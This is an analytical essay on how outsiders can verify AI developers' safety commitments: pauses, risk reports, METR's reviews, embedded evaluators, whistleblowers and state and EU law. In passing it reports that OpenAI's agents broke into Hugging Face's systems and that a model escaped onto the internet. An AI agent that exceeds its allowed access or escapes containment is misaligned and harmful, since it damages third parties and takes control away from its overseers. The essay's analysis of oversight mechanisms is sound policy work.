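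Outsiders can check a date more easily than a condition, but only if they can see the activity it applies to. Anyone can notice a public release, but pretraining starts inside a data centre, so the public has to take Anthropic's word that it did not begin before January.

### What the pauses cost

The companies have described their losses mostly in general terms. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Fortune reported on 1 September that Astra was already a few weeks late. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but the pause itself may have cost far more or less. On 30 November, OpenAI said its September pause had done real harm to its competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns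 4* (2026).

Anthropic also spoke of "costly delays". Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers.

Investors may not have seen the delay as a loss. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic's shares were up 8% around the time of the announcement, though the rise may have had other causes. A pause that raises a company's value is weaker evidence of good intentions than one that lowers it.

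OpenAI's response in July was also weak evidence, however much it cost. A company whose agents had just broken into another company's systems would want to close the leak even if it cared only about avoiding lawsuits. Its longer hold on the largest run is stronger evidence, because by then OpenAI had restored much of its other work and could have argued that the worst of the danger was over. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best evidence of the three, because a company that cared only about revenue would have been tempted to release the model with a warning.

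### Objections to the delays

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, have both criticised the delays as far too short. Six weeks may be enough to move staff and secure a computing cluster, but it is short for the problems Anthropic wants to solve, since alignment has been an open research problem for many years.

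A single delay also leaves the later pace of development unchanged. If abilities double every four months, for example, a developer that loses six weeks will always be about 21% behind where it would otherwise have been. The 14-day wait received less attention, but it applies to every generation, so its effect can grow and could eventually exceed that of the single delay. If nothing else fills the time, the wait adds up to six weeks after three generations and 20 weeks after ten.

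Another objection is that rivals continued. Anthropic kept releasing new models in the months before its own announcement, including updates to its Mythos and Fable models, and OpenAI's pauses in August and September had ended by the time Anthropic delayed its training. How much this matters depends on the gap between the companies. If the leading developer is two weeks ahead and pauses for six, its rival reaches the same point after two weeks, so the frontier, meaning the most capable model in the world, is delayed by only two weeks. If the leader is twelve weeks ahead, the pause delays the frontier by the full six weeks. If the developer that pauses is not the leader, the frontier does not slow down. Two developers that both paused for the same six weeks would delay the frontier by six weeks even if they were level.

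This objection applies only to pauses meant to slow the whole field. A pause to fix or protect a company's own model can succeed even if it has no effect on the pace of AI development. OpenAI stopped work in September because its model had reached the internet, and repairing the leak made that model safer regardless of what other companies did. Much of Anthropic's delay is also meant to protect its model weights from theft.

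Amodei answers complaints about the length of the wait by calling these measures a first, experimental step that Anthropic hopes to formalise over time. That is a fair defence of starting with 14 days, since nobody has much experience with such rules. But the result of an experiment should be able to change the plan. Anthropic could, for instance, count the serious flaws it finds in each new model during the first 14 days and during the following 60, and promise to lengthen the wait if many turn up in the later period.

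The disagreement over a longer pause is partly about whether rivals would get ahead and partly about whether a pause is desirable at all. Amodei argues that stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Only the first reason would disappear if every developer stopped together. thezvi therefore asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties.

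## Outside checks and legal force

Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its progress has been satisfactory, just as OpenAI decided that its repairs were good enough to resume training in October. To judge whether a company has kept such a promise, an outsider needs to know whether the model met the trigger, whether the work stopped, and why any threshold changed in the meantime.

### Risk reports and their reviewers

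A candid risk report can show whether a model has met a trigger. In its second risk report, a 186-page document from August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against known chemical and biological weapons had a gap that it failed to notice for eleven months, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the gap, and a company that cared only about its image would have left it out. But the report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before it was published, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

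A risk report also depends on the company's own reading of the evidence. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the rate of progress. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

Outside reviewers can test a developer's claims about risk. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions. For the February 2026 risk report, it also gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated AI research. METR (2026) expected the company to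 revise the public text, and published both versions of its own review with an appendix on the differences. Such a reviewer can catch a weak argument but has to trust the company's answers and may not know what else to ask for.

METR examined Anthropic more closely between 12 August and 29 October 2026, using data Anthropic provided on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR also concluded that the public version of the August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration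 that was occurring". Some of the gap between METR's figure and Anthropic's may come from different dates and definitions, because Anthropic's report stopped in July and compared its research with what it would have been without AI help, while METR compared the company with its own past.

Even this much access did not settle whether Anthropic had reached its threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought it had, based on METR's report and Anthropic's policy. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If progress runs at 2 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, then without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.1 at the top. A doubling from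 AI is therefore possible but somewhat above the central estimate. Cotra may still be right, because the policy offers more than one way to cross the threshold.

The public cannot check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this was a drawback but said, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but redactions this heavy are not inevitable. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR was able to state that the four developers covered had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

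### Evaluators inside the company

McCandlish also said that this review was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave those evaluators a broader job. They would check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

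On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or, generally, model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

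The companies had apparently wanted tighter terms. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story, cited two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. OpenAI had promised to match Anthropic's commitment but was still finalising its contracts with assessors on 9 October, according to its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

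People with staff access could probably tell whether Anthropic had started pretraining its next model before January. An extension of the earlier example shows the value of such knowledge. In the original example, an observer gave even odds that a developer was committed to its promise, and even odds that its model had met the trigger. When no pause came, the observer's probability of commitment fell by 11 points, whether or not the developer should have paused. The extension adds an evaluator who never makes a false accusation and reports a skipped pause with some fixed probability.

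| Chance that the evaluator reports a skipped pause | Average loss of trust if a pause was due | Loss of trust if no pause was due |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 points | 11 points |
| 40% | 19 points | 7 points |
| 80% | 31 points | 3 points |
| 100% | 37.5 points | 0 points |

A good evaluator nearly triples the penalty for cheating and removes most of the suspicion an honest company faces. If redactions kept the evaluator from reporting half of the breaches it otherwise would, its chance of reporting a breach would drop from 80% to 40%, and much of this benefit would disappear. An honest company therefore has its own reason to redact as little as it safely can.

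Six people may also miss a lot. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. The six also cannot easily ask for help, because even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

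A more worrying limit is that evaluators need the company to let them back in. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Its inquiry with Redwood Research into OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack shows this dependence. The inquiry was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The researchers praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings, but admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

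It is hardest to establish why a developer moved a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model after dropping its promise to define ASL-4 by then. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company's version history did not flag this change, although a redline linked on the same page discussed it. Readers can use a redline to compare the wording, but not to find out whether the people who changed it had just seen a bad test result. An embedded evaluator might have seen such a result, but lawyers usually help rewrite a policy like this, so excluding privileged information could hide the most important discussion from the evaluator.

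### Staff who speak up

Employees may know the result and the reasons for a change, but they risk their jobs by telling anyone. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three alleged that the company was punishing them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI said that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

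The evidence is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, the dismissals may discourage other staff. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC story, quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing serious risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to act. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who tells one about a skipped pause has weaker protection than one who tells the attorney general. In a public letter, evaluators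 and more than 200 researchers asked for protection from retaliation, and METR separately proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff.

### Promises clear enough to check

Neither an employee nor an evaluator can show that a company broke a promise if the promise is too vague. The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues measured how much developers had committed themselves to on paper. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each of their 780 judgments with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

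Scores for putting development on hold were weak, with none above 50% and eight at 25% or less. Scores for independent oversight were low too. Seven of the twelve got zero for the role of internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero.

The median developer could have tripled its score, to 54%, by adopting the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion. This weakens the objection that it is unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power. A more serious limitation is that the study scored documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The study also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the highest overall score went to a company that still promised to pause.

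### What the law adds

SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it, and review it every year. Within 30 days of a material change, they must publish the revised framework and a justification. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following the framework. The law makes a company's own promises enforceable, but it does not set danger thresholds or require a pause.

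This could help a company that wants to bind itself. If its framework under the law said it would not raise a threshold for twelve months, or without six months' notice, raising the threshold early would arguably break the framework, and the attorney general could go to court. Without such a clause, the company can explain a change after releasing the model, as long as it meets the 30-day limit. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

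New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law in most respects. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 addresses outside audits. A legal audit requirement would be most useful if it stopped companies from controlling who audits them and what the auditors can see.

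In Europe, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must keep a changelog explaining how and why they changed their framework, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days. They must reassess the framework every year, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that it, or their adherence to it, has been materially undermined. They may continue to develop or sell a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This comes closer to a legal duty to pause than anything in California's law, although the company judges the risks first, by its own criteria.

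The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in September 2026, encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" but does not say how such reviews should work. Trump called the accord "morally binding". No court can enforce it, so a company that ignored it would risk only public disapproval for breaking its commitment, and surveys suggest that a good explanation can remove most of that disapproval.

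### Fines and the price of a delay

The table compares the largest fines with the income of an invented developer that earns $50 billion a year.

| Source of the penalty | Largest fine | Time the developer needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | About 10 minutes, then half an hour |
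| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | About 11 days |
| White House Accord | None | None |

Even the smallest company that SB 53 covers would earn $1 million in about 18 hours.

A delay does not usually stop all of a company's income. If a six-week delay cut the developer's revenue over that period by 5%, the loss would be about $290 million. California would have to prove about 290 separate violations for its fines to match that loss, while under European law a 19% chance of the maximum fine would be enough. If a court counted each day of a six-week breach as a violation, California's limit would rise to $42 million, still far below the loss from pausing.

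The law can do more than fine a company. An attorney general can investigate, and a court ruling that the company broke its framework would remove the doubt that normally protects it. In the example above, removing that doubt raises the loss of trust from 11 points to 37.5. For a company that depends on large customers and a good reputation, this loss may be worse than the fine.

### Whether liability makes companies promise less

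If the law punishes a company for breaking its own promises, the company can protect itself by promising less. OpenAI (2026) already keeps its legal duties and its voluntary safety rules in separate documents. Anthropic did the same when it wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi sees this as proof that Anthropic is willing to write one document for the law and another "for real". The ban on misleading statements may still apply to the voluntary documents, because it covers a company's statements about managing catastrophic risk in general.

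Anthropic withdrew its pause promise less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which fits the objection. But the company did not list liability among its reasons, and a $1 million fine is too small to explain such a large change.

The objection becomes stronger as fines grow. Suppose a clear promise earns a company trust worth $20 million, and the company thinks there is a 10% chance that it will break the promise. A $1 million fine would cost it only $100,000 on average. A fine of $1.5 billion, the European maximum for the invented developer, would cost it $150 million on average, so it would not make the promise. A company with only a 1% chance of breaking the promise would lose $15 million on average and would still make it. Large fines therefore mostly deter the companies that are most likely to break their promises.

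Even an honest company may face a 10% chance of breaking its promise because it cannot predict how its tests will turn out. A law could allow for this by punishing only unreasonable breaches. It could also set a minimum that every framework has to include, so that companies could not escape liability by promising nothing. The EU's code does more to set such a minimum than California's law, which lists topics that a framework must cover but lets the company decide how much to promise on each.

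### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Three would help outsiders check what a company is doing: compulsory risk assessments, tests backed by audits, and embedded evaluators. The other two would limit how fast companies can develop AI, one by stopping AI from building its own successors unaided and the other by slowing work at the frontier generally.

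thezvi supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that anyone can write the requirement so that an unwilling company could not game it. In his view, the reports are good only to the extent that the companies follow the spirit of the exercise. He has the same worry about tests and audits, which the major developers already carry out to some extent. As for embedded evaluators, he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI made an excellent commitment but have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. A law could at least fix the terms of access, so that evaluators would not have to negotiate them with the company they are examining.

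The speed limits would include Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting period. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to commercial pressure. A law that applied to every developer would relieve some of that pressure. The law would also depend on the embedded evaluators to confirm when training ended and what the model did during the wait.

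Amodei also argues that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. thezvi agrees on both points, and both writers think liability is not enough by itself. A court can award damages only after the harm has happened, and a company cannot pay out more than it owns.
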